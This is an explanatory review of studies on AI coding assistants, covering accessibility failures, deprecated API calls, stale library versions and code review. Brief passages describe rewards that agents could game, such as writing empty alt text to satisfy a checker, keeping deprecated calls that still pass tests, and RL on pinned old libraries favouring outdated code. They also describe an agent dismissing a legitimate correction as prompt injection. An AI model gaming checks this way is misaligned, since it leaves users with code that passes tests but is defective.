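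In the study, all 29 sites with no declared language were Catalog sites, and none of the 60 others had the problem. The cause seems more likely to be a difference in how the researchers set up or audited that project than the models. Only one site violated criterion 3.3.2, which the sign-up form's email field fails, but the checkers could well have missed other cases because W3C's rule for automated checks allows a placeholder to serve as a field's name.

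#### How to read the accessibility score

Huq and colleagues also gave each site a score out of 100:

score = 100 × (1 − (VP + CB) / 2)

VP is the share of the site's elements that have a violation. CB is the number of criteria the site violates, divided by the number that the checkers cover. CB keeps one repeated fault, such as pale grey text, from dominating the result.

The mean score was 88.33, but a site can score this high with many faults. For example, a site where 14% of the elements have a violation and 9% of the criteria fail, which is close to the average, scores 88.5. The score also does not reflect how much each fault matters. A site whose only defect was an unnamed button for submitting an order would score close to 100, but some blind customers would be unable to buy anything.

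Scores differed significantly between models. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 92.85, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 90.20, Qwen3.8-Max 89.19 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.77. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest of the four, but on the Last Secure Code Benchmark it had the highest joint pass rate of the three models that both studies tested, so a model that writes relatively secure code will not necessarily write accessible pages. The choice of agent and the amount of reasoning made no significant difference. Each model's average comes from only nine sites, and the best and worst of three attempts with the same configuration differed by 6.6 points on average.

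#### What the agents checked

Of the 90 sites, 80 passed every functional test, and the average score was 97.83%. Huq and colleagues report no association between functional correctness and accessibility, as one would expect if accessibility defects don't affect the functional score. However, they give no statistic for this, and with 80 sites tied at 100%, there was little variation in correctness to compare with accessibility. The stronger evidence is that all 80 fully functional sites had accessibility violations.

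In an average run, the agents took 79 actions, 38 of which were checks on the finished site. But none of the checks in any of the 90 runs was specifically about accessibility.

Summaries of the models' reasoning were readable for 81 runs, and 39 of these (48%) mentioned accessibility at least once, usually in connection with names for controls or page structure. Sites from those 39 runs scored 89.73 on average, about one point above the overall mean, and the number of mentions had no significant association with the score. A model can try to produce readable text and still choose `#777777`, because it can't easily tell that the colour fails without calculating its contrast ratio.

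### Three blind testers

Huq and colleagues paid three blind testers to use six of the sites. Three were ordinary generated sites, one from each project, and the other three were generated with the same configurations plus instructions about accessibility. The researchers picked the ordinary sites from the highest-scoring quarter of each project, so the testers would probably have had more trouble with a typical site.

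The checkers flagged 15 elements on the ordinary Planner site, where the testers reported ten, seven and five problems. They flagged 25 elements on the Travel site, where the testers reported only two, two and three. The number of flagged elements was therefore a poor guide to how hard a site was to use. Contrast problems could explain much of the difference, because they make up most of what the checkers flag and do not affect someone who listens to the page. They matter a great deal to people with low vision, but none of the testers had low vision. Three people and three sites are also too few to estimate how many problems a typical user would meet.

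### Adding instructions about accessibility

Developers can give an agent a Skill, which is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts. The agent loads it when a task matches its description. Huq and colleagues found 3,658 different Skills on GitHub that were mainly about web accessibility, and selected two. One tells the agent how to audit a site against many WCAG criteria. The other covers contrast and includes three scripts that calculate it. The researchers edited both so that the agent would use them without being asked after it built the site. They then reran 24 of the original configurations with each Skill.

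| Average over 24 matched sites | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with a contrast violation | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional correctness | 97.44% | 78.43% | 94.27% |
| Runs with an accessibility check | 0 | 11 | 19 |
| Tokens used | 2.84 million | 4.36 million | 4.01 million |

Both Skills raised the accessibility score significantly, but no site became fully accessible. With the general Skill, 19 sites improved and five got worse. The gains came from Planner and Travel, while Catalog's average dropped slightly.

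Better contrast could explain almost the whole improvement. Because the formula halves VP, a fall of 7.93 points in contrast violations can add as much as 3.97 points to the score, and the general Skill added 4.07. Other failures, including most of those a blind user would encounter, seem to have changed little on balance. This is consistent with the blind testers' reports, in which the number of problems across the three pairs of sites fell only from 38 to 32. Of the nine comparisons (three testers, three pairs), five showed fewer problems with the general Skill, three showed the same number and one showed more.

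Some repairs created new barriers. Agents with the general Skill gave controls longer `aria-label` names but often left out the words shown on the screen. The longer names may be clearer to screen reader users, but when they omit the visible words, people who control the page by voice can no longer use those words to select the control.

The general Skill also reduced functional correctness by 19.01 points, while the contrast Skill, which mostly leads to colour changes, reduced it by only 3.17. On the Planner sites, the general Skill lowered functional correctness from 93.06% to 62.50%. These averages are consistent with a few sites breaking completely. Three failures and five perfect scores among the eight Planner sites would give exactly 62.5%, and one failure and seven perfect scores among the eight Travel sites would give that project's 87.5%. Other combinations would produce the same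 figures, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, an agent that reruns the functional tests after its accessibility repairs should easily notice the broken sites.

Simply asking for accessibility may not be enough either. KESQ's *Study* (2026) describes a test by AudioEye, a company that sells accessibility services. AudioEye asked five AI coding tools to build a news site, an online shop and a financial services site, all meeting WCAG, and found that the tools did not meet basic accessibility standards.

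### Generated code compared with human code

None of these results shows that agents do worse than people. Huq and colleagues had no human developers build the same sites. Their failure rate of 100% also can't be compared with WebAIM's 95.9%, because three checkers run along a user's path through a whole site will find more problems than a single checker run on a home page.

In *Human or LLM?*, Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2025) compared human and model-written code more closely, using ten open-source web projects, including the websites of Django and Flutter. They split the files that control each page's appearance into small blocks. A model summarised each block, and a separate copy of the same model, which could not see the original, wrote new code from the summary. The prompts did not mention accessibility. The researchers then replaced the original blocks with the new ones, confirmed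 by eye that each page had kept its structure, and ran two accessibility checkers on both versions.

The violation rate is the number of elements with an accessibility violation divided by the number that could have had one. With IBM's checker, the rate was 42.5% for the human code, 34.7% for GPT-4o and 34.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder. With QualWeb, the rates were 12.5%, 10.5% and 11.3%, respectively.

Most of GPT-4o's average advantage over the human code comes from two of the ten projects. Foundation and Flutter account for more than four-fifths of its average improvement on IBM's checker, and Flutter alone accounts for more than three-quarters on QualWeb. Without those two projects, GPT-4o and the human programmers would have similar averages. On each checker, GPT-4o did better than the human code in six projects and worse in the other four.

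IBM's checker found about half as many contrast violations in GPT-4o's code as in the human programmers' code, and GPT-4o's code had over 70% fewer problems with alternative text. But both models handled ARIA worse than the programmers did. ARIA is hard to use well because its attributes have to agree with one another and with the rest of the page. A model that writes one block at a time may give two parts of a page the same name, or refer to an element that does not exist.

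Asking these models for accessible code did not reliably help. With a plain instruction to follow accessibility guidelines, GPT-4o's rate on IBM's checker worsened from 34.7% to 38.6%. With dozens of correct and incorrect examples, it reached 44.9%, which is worse than the human code. Suh and colleagues found that the models added accessibility attributes that conflicted with existing code. They lowered the rate to 29.2% by having the model write the code first, then giving it a report on the specific violations and telling it to repair only those. On QualWeb, however, GPT-4o did slightly worse with this method than with no accessibility instruction.

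Models improved on human contrast in this study but failed on contrast in all 90 sites of the later one. Both results can hold because halving the number of faint elements still leaves some on many pages. The tasks also differ, because the models in this study rewrote one block within a human designer's page, whereas the agents in the later study chose the whole colour scheme.

#### Whether assistants make the web worse

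In the comparison, two models from 2024 did about as well on accessibility as the programmers of well-known projects, or somewhat better, when writing similar blocks of code. The projects all had more than 20 contributors, so their code is unlikely to be worse than that of an average site. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a model writes less accessible code than the person it replaces.

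Assistants could still make websites less accessible on average by changing how people build them. In WebAIM's 2025 scan, home pages made with Webflow, a visual site builder, had 28.4 errors on average, and those using Divi, a WordPress theme builder, had 27.6, compared with 51 for all pages. The tools may not account for the whole difference, since their users probably build simpler sites. But if a shop owner who would have used such a tool now prompts an agent for a custom site, that site could well be less accessible, even if the agent writes better code than most programmers. Assistants could also reduce accessibility by spreading the use of ARIA. News Wire reports that in the 2026 scan, pages with ARIA had 59 errors on average and pages without it had 42, although WebAIM warns that the pages with ARIA are also more complex.

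Testing these possibilities would require several years of accessibility data on pages whose origin is known. Current evidence supports only the narrower claim that agents do not produce accessible sites by default.

Better assistive software might make up for some of this, for example by guessing from its icon what an unnamed button does. Many users already rely on AI in some form. But in WebAIM's latest survey of screen reader users, 84% thought that more accessible websites would have a bigger impact than better assistive technology, according to Pope Tech's *The Human Side of the Web with Jared Smith* (2026).

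### Developers who do not ask

A careful person could correct much of what an assistant gets wrong. In *CodeA11y*, Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025) observed 16 programmers, nearly all students, to see whether this happens. Fourteen were unfamiliar with WCAG. The researchers told participants the study was about the usability of AI programming tools, then asked them to edit the code of the Kubernetes and BBC News websites. The tasks were to make a button more visible, add a subscription form, add a section of linked articles and improve an image for search engines. Each task involved an accessibility requirement that the instructions did not mention. Every participant worked on one site with GitHub Copilot and on the other without it.

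None of the participants asked Copilot for accessible code, not even the two who knew the accessibility guidelines. Their requests were about appearance and function, such as a grey background for the form. Copilot sometimes added a proper label anyway by following the pattern of other forms on the site. Other times, it generated an image with empty alternative text and a comment to fill it in, and participants pasted the code without changing it. Some deleted a `<label>` that Copilot had written. Most knew little about accessibility, so they had no good way to judge whether the result was right.

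Overall, the accessibility of the finished work did not differ significantly between the two conditions. With 16 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Its observations of how people used the suggestions are probably more informative than the comparison.

Mowar and colleagues then built CodeA11y, a Copilot extension with three parts, each of which prompts GPT-4o. The first assumes the programmer doesn't know about accessibility, so it writes accessible code without being asked. The second reads an automated checker's error log and suggests repairs related to the current conversation. The third looks for steps that only the programmer can complete, such as describing an image, and shows a one-line reminder.

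In a second study, 20 new participants from a similar background did the same tasks with CodeA11y and with ordinary Copilot, and were significantly more likely to produce accessible code with CodeA11y. CodeA11y's reminders depend on a person reading them and knowing what each image is for. When someone asks an agent for a whole site and never opens the code, the agent would have to write the image descriptions itself or ask for them.

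### What an automated checker cannot judge

The empty alternative text in that study points to a limit that affects nearly all the figures above. Suppose that a travel site shows its expenses as an image, and consider four ways to include it:

```html
<img src="expenses.png">
<img src="expenses.png" alt="">
<img src="expenses.png" alt="Chart">
<img src="expenses.png" alt="Expenses: hotels €900, trains €400, food €350">
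```

A checker rejects the first line because the alternative text is missing. It accepts the second because an empty description is the correct way to mark a decorative image that a screen reader should skip. The third gives a blind reader almost no information, and a checker might at most issue a warning. Only the fourth is useful, but a checker would also accept it if the amounts were wrong. An agent could clear the error on the first line most easily by writing the second, and a training reward based on the checker would have the same weakness.

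Some bad image descriptions are easy to recognise. In 2025 WebAIM found that 13.4% of the images with alternative text had a questionable or repetitive description, such as "image" or a file name. To judge whether a plausible description is accurate and gives readers the information they need at that point in the page, a reviewer has to know what the image shows and why it is there. Similarly, a reviewer has to know what a button does to recognise that "Submit" is the wrong name for one that deletes an account.

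Mowar and colleagues cite earlier research in which automated checkers often detected less than half of WCAG violations and raised false alarms. A site with no detected errors may therefore still have barriers, and the 90 generated sites probably had more than the 80 per site that the checkers found.

Two accessibility checkers can report very different violation rates for the same page. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the human-written code of the Django website had a violation rate of 89.4% by IBM's checker and 2.1% by QualWeb. The two programs apply different rules and count different elements as at risk of a violation, so the rates are useful mainly for comparing versions of a page under the same checker.

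Language models can check some things that fixed rules cannot, such as whether a description matches its image. Mowar and colleagues cite studies in which language models detected more problems than traditional tools. But a model may lack the context needed to determine why the image is on the page, and it cannot reproduce a disabled person's experience of using the site.

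## Deprecated interfaces and outdated library versions

A deprecated call was often correct when the programmer wrote it and became a defect later because the library changed, unlike an SQL query built by joining strings, which is unsafe from the start. For example, the machine-learning library PyTorch has a function for solving least-squares problems, such as finding the line that best fits some data. The function was once called `torch.gels()`, but the maintainers deprecated that name in favour of `torch.lstsq()` in August 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq()` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq()` in June 2021. Code that followed the official advice in 2020 was therefore outdated a year later.

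A model trained on flawless code would still write outdated calls once the libraries changed. Developers could remove deprecated calls from the training data, but they would have to repeat this and retrain the model each time a library changed. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) consider this impractical.

### Deprecated calls and removed calls

A deprecated call passes its tests until the maintainers remove the function, after which any test that runs the line fails.

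He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, traced 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes in 33 Python libraries. For each one, they ran the same sample call on successive releases. In 68.6% of cases, the call still worked after the maintainers announced the deprecation. In the rest, it had stopped working by the time of the announcement, so users apparently had no grace period. By August 2025, 753 of the 830 had lost their original definition in the source code, stopped running, or both.

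For about a quarter of those 753, the definition was removed and the call stopped working in different releases. Usually the definition was removed first and a forwarding name kept old calls working, as in version 1.8.0 of SciPy, a scientific library. In Gensim, a text-analysis library, the call failed in version 1.0.0 although the definition stayed until 4.0.0. A tool that only reads the library's source code can therefore be wrong about whether a call works. Running the call is more reliable, but a successful run doesn't show that the maintainers advise against using it.

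### Old calls in old surroundings

Wang, Huang and colleagues ran the first systematic study of deprecated calls in generated code. They collected 145 pairs of a deprecated call and its replacement from the release notes of eight Python libraries. In public repositories, they found 9,022 functions that used one of the deprecated calls and 19,103 that used one of the replacements. They cut each function off just before the line containing the call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, write the next line.

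Between 9% and 23% of the completions used either the deprecated call or its replacement. Of those, 25–37% used the deprecated call, depending on the model. The surrounding code made a much larger difference than the model did. The models used the deprecated call 70–90% of the time in functions whose author had used it, and 9–18% of the time in functions whose author had used the replacement.

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts. This study had about twice as many up-to-date functions as outdated ones, and CodeLlama's overall rate was 34%. With equal numbers of each, the rate would have been about 47%.

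Following the surrounding code is also sometimes right. A project that runs on PyTorch 1.8 cannot call `torch.linalg.lstsq()`, which arrived in version 1.9. In one of the prompts, an earlier line checks that PyTorch is version 1.9 or later, which shows that the new call is available. The study counts the old call as deprecated whether or not the project can use the new one. The 9–18% figure is better evidence of a defect because, in those cases, the original author had already moved to the new call.

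The rates also varied by library. The models used the deprecated call roughly 50–70% of the time for PyTorch, compared with about 20% or less for NumPy and scikit-learn. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that an old call is harder to avoid when the maintainers have only moved the function, as with `lstsq`, because programmers use the old and new names in nearly identical code. The rates fit this explanation only loosely. Of the eight libraries, Seaborn, a charting library, had the least similarity between the code around its old and new calls, but the models still used its deprecated calls 20–60% of the time.

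All seven models are now old, but newer tools have the same problem. In May 2026, da Mota (2026), in *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, had three tools build the same wildlife-tracking website three times each. A static analyzer reported 204 uses of deprecated interfaces in the three sites from Lovable, more than half of all the issues it found there. No single problem dominated the results for the other two tools, v0 and Replit. Da Mota attributes the warnings to old training data. Lovable's starting template could also be responsible, since it could copy the same deprecated call into many files.

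### ReplaceAPI and InsertPrompt

Wang, Huang and colleagues also tested two repairs, both of which need a list that pairs each deprecated call with its replacement.

ReplaceAPI corrects deprecated calls while the model is generating code. It deletes the deprecated call and everything after it, inserts the name of the replacement, and has the model continue from there. InsertPrompt instead adds a comment to the code with an instruction to use the replacement rather than the deprecated call, then asks the model for a new completion.

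The researchers tried ReplaceAPI and InsertPrompt on cases where the original code used the new call but the model generated the old one. ReplaceAPI produced the new call in 85–99.6% of these cases, depending on the model. InsertPrompt's rate ranged from 26% for the smallest model to 97% for GPT-3.5. The researchers could not test ReplaceAPI on GPT-3.5 because outside users cannot control how it generates text token by token.

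A repair needs the right function name and correct code around it. With ReplaceAPI, 31–48% of the completed lines matched the original author's line exactly, compared with 20.5% for GPT-3.5 with InsertPrompt. Some of the other lines may also work, but the study did not run the code. In one clear failure, the software inserted `tf.saved_model.load` and the model continued with `_meta_graph_def`, which produced a call to a different function. Most replacements in He and Xiao's collection take the same parameters as the call they replace, so these repairs should often be simple. Repairs are harder when the arguments or returned values have changed.

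Someone also has to keep the list current. An entry that replaces `torch.gels()` with `torch.lstsq()` was good advice in 2020, but `torch.lstsq()` is now deprecated too. Later researchers have tried to change the model instead. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes AdaLoRA-L, which edits a model's parameters to favour a chosen replacement, but the edit also goes out of date when that replacement is deprecated.

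### Strict and lenient scoring

*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a score changes when deprecated calls count as errors. The benchmark gives a model a task and a list of installed libraries with exact versions, then runs the model's code in that environment. Lenient scoring accepts any program that passes the tests, as a test-based reward does. Strict scoring also requires the program to avoid deprecated calls.

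They compared the two scores on 82 tasks in which both a current call and a deprecated one would work. In one version of the exercise, the model wrote the program from a description. In the other, called migration, it received a program that worked with one set of library versions and adapted it to another set. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers tried three ways of helping it:

- Retrieval puts documentation and examples for the installed versions into the prompt.
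- The memory method saves internal data that the model has computed for a particular environment, and loads the data before the model starts writing.
- The expert method adds small trained modules, each for a group of library versions, and a selector that decides which ones to use.

| Task | Method | Lenient | Strict | Gap (points) | Working programs with no deprecated call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
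| Writing | No help | 30.49% | 21.95% | 8.54 | 72% |
| Writing | Retrieval | 28.05% | 24.39% | 3.66 | 87% |
| Writing | Memory | 32.93% | 23.17% | 9.76 | 70% |
| Writing | Experts | 31.71% | 26.83% | 4.88 | 85% |
| Migration | No help | 64.63% | 42.68% | 21.95 | 66% |
| Migration | Retrieval | 67.07% | 43.90% | 23.17 | 65% |
| Migration | Memory | 74.39% | 45.12% | 29.27 | 61% |
| Migration | Experts | 80.49% | 50.00% | 30.49 | 62% |

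The memory method's gap is 9.76 points for writing and 29.27 for migration, compared with 3.66 and 23.17 for retrieval. Memory's 29.27 and retrieval's 3.66 are not directly comparable because the first is for migration and the second for writing. With 82 tasks, the writing gaps amount to eight programs for memory and three for retrieval, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

The gap between the two scores can also shrink because fewer programs work at all. In writing, retrieval lowered the lenient score by two tasks and raised the strict score by two. The last column of the table, which divides the strict score by the lenient one, avoids this problem. By that measure, none of the methods helped in migration, where roughly a third or more of the working programs still contained a deprecated call. This is probably because the model starts from a program full of old calls,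 and keeping the ones that still run is the easiest way to pass the tests.

Developers may draw different conclusions depending on how tasks are scored. On migration tasks, the expert method solved 13 more than the unaided model under lenient scoring, but only six more under strict scoring.

### Which versions models name

A programmer also must choose which version of a library to install, and an old version can contain security holes that the maintainers have since fixed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. In one condition, the prompt told the model to write a version number beside each library it imported. In the other, the model wrote a `requirements.txt` file, which lists the libraries a Python project needs.

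The format had a large effect. GPT-5.4 specified a version for 95% of libraries in the first condition and 6% in the second. When no version is specified, the installer usually fetches the newest release it can, which avoids old releases but makes the result less predictable.

When the models did name versions beside the imports, they tended to name old ones. Each model's median choice was 9 to 31 months older than its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. (For most of the open models, the researchers had to ask the model for its cutoff, which is unreliable.) For GPT-5.4, the gap was about 16 months. A release that has been popular for years appears in far more files and tutorials than one from last month, so a model that reproduces common patterns will tend to name the older one. The ten models also often named the same version. Three-quarters of the version numbers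 they gave for Requests, a library for fetching web pages, were 2.31.0.

In the first condition, between 37% and 56% of each model's answers involved at least one library release with a known vulnerability. Most of those vulnerabilities were public before the model's cutoff. But these percentages overstate the effect of the models' choices, because when a model gave no version, the researchers assumed the newest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases had known vulnerabilities. The paper lists Django 6.0.1 as the vulnerable release that models "specified" most often. That release dates from early 2026, after GPT-5.4's cutoff, yet the paper also reports that GPT-5.4 never named a release later than its cutoff.

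In the first condition, where GPT-5.4 named nearly all its library versions, 46% of its answers were exposed, compared with 28% in the second, where it named hardly any. Its preference for old releases may therefore account for roughly 18 percentage points of the 46%. An exposed program isn't necessarily open to attack, because it may never use the vulnerable part of the library.

Old library versions also stopped programs from running. Python 3.12 removed `distutils`, a module that many older libraries need during installation. On Python 3.10, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers to a second set of tasks installed properly and passed a check of their calls. For the same set of answers on Python 3.12, the figure was only 34%.

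Wang, Wu and colleagues added an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.4's answers exposed to such vulnerabilities fell only from 46% to 44%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 51% to 55%. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, by contrast, one sentence about security nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate. A model may be able to write a parameterised query and need only a reminder, but to follow the instruction about versions, it would have to recall which of a library's many releases have a recorded vulnerability.

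Supplying a suitable version for each library worked much better. It cut the exposed share to between 11% and 28%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate on the second set of tasks rose from 7% to 46%. Some exposure remained because a few libraries had no release free of known vulnerabilities and the models added libraries not on the list.

### Agents that can look versions up

A coding agent can look up library versions in a package registry, the online catalogue from which software downloads libraries, instead of relying on memory. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) tested how often agents do this. They wrote 60 requests for features that would probably need a library, without naming one, and ran each request three times. They called a version stale if the agent's version declaration excluded the newest release.

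Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 29% of the runs in which it used the expected library. OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. These averages conceal a sharp divide between types of package:

| Type of package | Claude Opus 5.5, stale runs | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, stale runs |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated project tasks) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
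| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

Without GitHub Actions, the rates would be 10% and 22%. The agents mostly used commands such as `npm install`, which fetch the newest release automatically. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote a version from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the newest release was 7.0.1. For Maven, Opus checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14.

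A lookup did not always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date. In another run, it found that the newest release of a MySQL library was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a tool that makes the lookup compulsory. When an agent tries to save a list of libraries, YUL checks each one against the registry and blocks the save if any version is stale or any library doesn't exist. It then sends the agent the newest version number, and the agent tries again. With YUL, 39 of 42 stale Opus runs and 52 of 54 stale DeepSeek runs ended on the newest release.

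YUL's version numbers were newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs DeepSeek treated the correction as a possible prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. In one run it responded that "v7 doesn't exist". Opus never did this, perhaps because Claude Code's instructions are to treat messages from such checks as coming from the user. OpenCode passed the same message on as an error from the file-writing tool, without showing who wrote it.

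### When an old version is the right choice

Some of the outdated versions in the YUL study were deliberate. Both agents used an old release of a Go library because newer releases needed a later version of Go than the machine had. For a Kotlin project that had to run on Java 7, both usually chose Kotlin 1.5.32 or 1.6.21, which still support it. DeepSeek found a suitable release by building the project with progressively older versions until one worked.

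Sharma and colleagues count these choices as stale and count a run as a success for YUL if the agent then moves to the newest release. That move could break a program that must run on Java 7. In one of YUL's three failures with Opus, the agent kept an old version for compatibility. Some teams also wait several days before adopting any new release, so that others have time to discover whether it is faulty or malicious, and YUL would block that policy.

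A fairer measure would separate old versions chosen for a reason from those an agent simply reproduced from its training data. That requires knowing the project's constraints, which a registry lookup cannot provide.

### Writing for a specified version

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can write code for a specified library version, old or new. The benchmark has 328 Python problems about changes that broke existing code. Each problem names a library version released between 2014 and 2023, and hidden tests run the answer with that version installed. In one problem, the model must draw a chart with seaborn 0.13.0 and set how smooth its curves are. GPT-4o mini used the `bw` argument, which that release had deprecated in favour of two others.

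The best models of the time solved 48–51% of the problems, although most of the library versions were old enough to be in their training data. The models had presumably seen code for several versions of each library and could not reliably distinguish between them.

Web search did not fix this problem. GPT-4o solved 49% of the problems unaided, but 24–34% as an agent, depending on which of three search tools it had. The agent software may account for part of the drop, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did not improve much with search either, solving 45% unaided and 44–47% with it. A search for a function's name can easily return advice for the wrong version of the library. When the agents could also run their code with the right libraries installed, results improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and search tool, and the best combination solved 55%.

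Documentation that the researchers had collected for these problems helped more than open search, raising GPT-4.1 from 48.5% to 58.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model in that test, reached 59.4%. Showing a model the error from one failed test and letting it try again often helped even more, and raised GPT-4.1 to 63.4%.

However, error messages help only when code fails. Calling a removed function produces an error that often identifies the problem, but a deprecated function still works, so an agent that stops as soon as the tests pass has no reason to replace it. Current models would probably score higher on GitChameleon 2.0, but better debugging alone would not remove deprecated calls that still work.

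### Training on tasks with old libraries

Reinforcement learning on code needs tasks whose tests give the same result every time, so developers have a good reason to pin (fix) the library versions. If those versions are old, the reward could teach a model to prefer old calls. Suppose that a task needs a least-squares solution and that the model writes eight programs, six with `torch.lstsq()` and two with `torch.linalg.lstsq()`, all otherwise correct. Under the basic version of GRPO described earlier, the result depends on the installed release:

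| Installed PyTorch | Programs that pass | Update for each old call | Update for each new call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, before the new call existed | The six with the old call | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1.9, where both calls work | All eight | 0 | 0 |
| A release without the old call | The two with the new call | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The middle row is the only case in which the deprecated call is a defect that the reward doesn't measure. The reward encourages the call with the oldest release and discourages it with the newest.

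Indirect evidence supports the premise that the installed version determines which code passes. In *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026) ran 316 Python tasks with older and newer releases of the same libraries. Without version information, GPT-OSS-20B passed 25% of the tasks with the old libraries and 35% with the new ones, while Kimi-K2.5 passed 32% and 41%. A model trained in the older environments could therefore earn more reward by writing older code.

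Le-Anh and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any on these tasks, so they did not measure whether pinned environments make models prefer deprecated calls in later work. That claim is inferred from how the reward works.

The effect could also be good. If an agent can see which versions are installed, the same reward encourages it to check them and write code to match, which is what a user with an old project needs. A lasting preference for old calls is more likely if the version is hidden from the model, or if nearly all the training tasks date from the same few years, so that the old call is right almost every time and checking the version doesn't increase the reward. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with old libraries and one with new, and then count the deprecated calls each writes in an environment where both old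 and new calls work.

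## How defects get past review and how long they stay

After an assistant writes a defect, the programmer who asked for the code may notice it while reading, an analyzer may flag it, a reviewer may reject it, or somebody may find it later while working on the same file. These checks depend on different information. The programmer may not know the risk, even though they know what the code is for. An analyzer applies general rules but usually lacks the project's own. A reviewer mostly looks at the lines that changed, so they can easily overlook a missing label or safety check.

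### Programmers working with an assistant

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports a widely cited experiment on the first of these checks. The researchers gave 33 people an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and had 14 others work without one. Most participants were students. The table shows the share of answers that the researchers judged fully secure.

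| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database table (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assistant gave one participant a signing function that worked but was insecure. The participant added a missing import, wrote tests for correctness, and submitted the function once it passed.

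The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because each person in the control group accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for experience, the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The database result is also uncertain. In the paper's text, 36% of answers written with the assistant and 7% of those written without it were open to SQL injection, but the paper's table gives the second figure as 21%. If 21% is right, the gap could easily be due to chance.

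On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. People who trusted the assistant more tended to give less secure answers. On the folder task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 among people with secure answers.

Two trials from 2026 did not find that assistants make code less secure. In one, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers built the login and link-management functions of a web application. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. The groups' security scores did not differ significantly, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized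 effect, so the study could have missed a small one.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers on two Java tasks. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot and the other without it. Copilot helped them write working code. On the harder task, counting a user's unread Gmail messages, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it. But no one wrote a fully secure program, with or without Copilot. On the other task, opening an encrypted connection, no one's code checked that the certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for a different site could impersonate the server. Because everyone failed several of the same security requirements, the trial could not have shown that Copilot makes those failures more common.

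The trial supports the finding about overconfidence, but not the idea that assistants cause it. After each task, the developers rated whether they had solved it securely. Only eight of 44 disagreed that they had when working alone, and three of 44 when working with Copilot. The difference was not significant.

Mousavi and colleagues told the developers that security would be assessed, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. In the study by Mowar and colleagues, the instructions did not mention accessibility, and nobody asked for accessible code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews with 15 engineers and observation of their work, found that assistants leave out security constraints unless someone asks for them.

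The researchers reopened 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code based on security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the encrypted connection could use an outdated protocol, but only 42% of the missing name checks. For the Gmail task, Copilot did not mention three protections that every program lacked.

### Analyzers without the project's rules

In many projects, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, a proposal that others can discuss before a maintainer merges it. Automated tools often scan it first. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested how much such tools find with their standard settings. The study used 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects, in five languages, with 31 planted defects. Most of the defects broke a rule of the particular project. For example, a project might forbid its storage code from depending on its web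 pages:

```python
# storage/users.py
from web.routes import current_user
```

The import is valid Python and might be acceptable in another project. An analyzer can flag it only if someone has added a rule against it.

Nine free tools together detected eight of the 31 defects. The Rust compiler, run with a checker called Clippy, found six of the ten in Rust code. Semgrep found two, Pylint and SonarQube found one each, and the other five found none; some tools found the same defect. The remaining 23 broke a project convention, a rule about which parts of the code may depend on which, or a requirement to include a test with each new component. Maintainers often write such rules only in a guide for contributors, or don't write them down at all. The Rust compiler did better partly because one project's build settings enforced its ban on "unsafe" code, and partly because some of the planted dependencies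 formed a loop that cannot compile.

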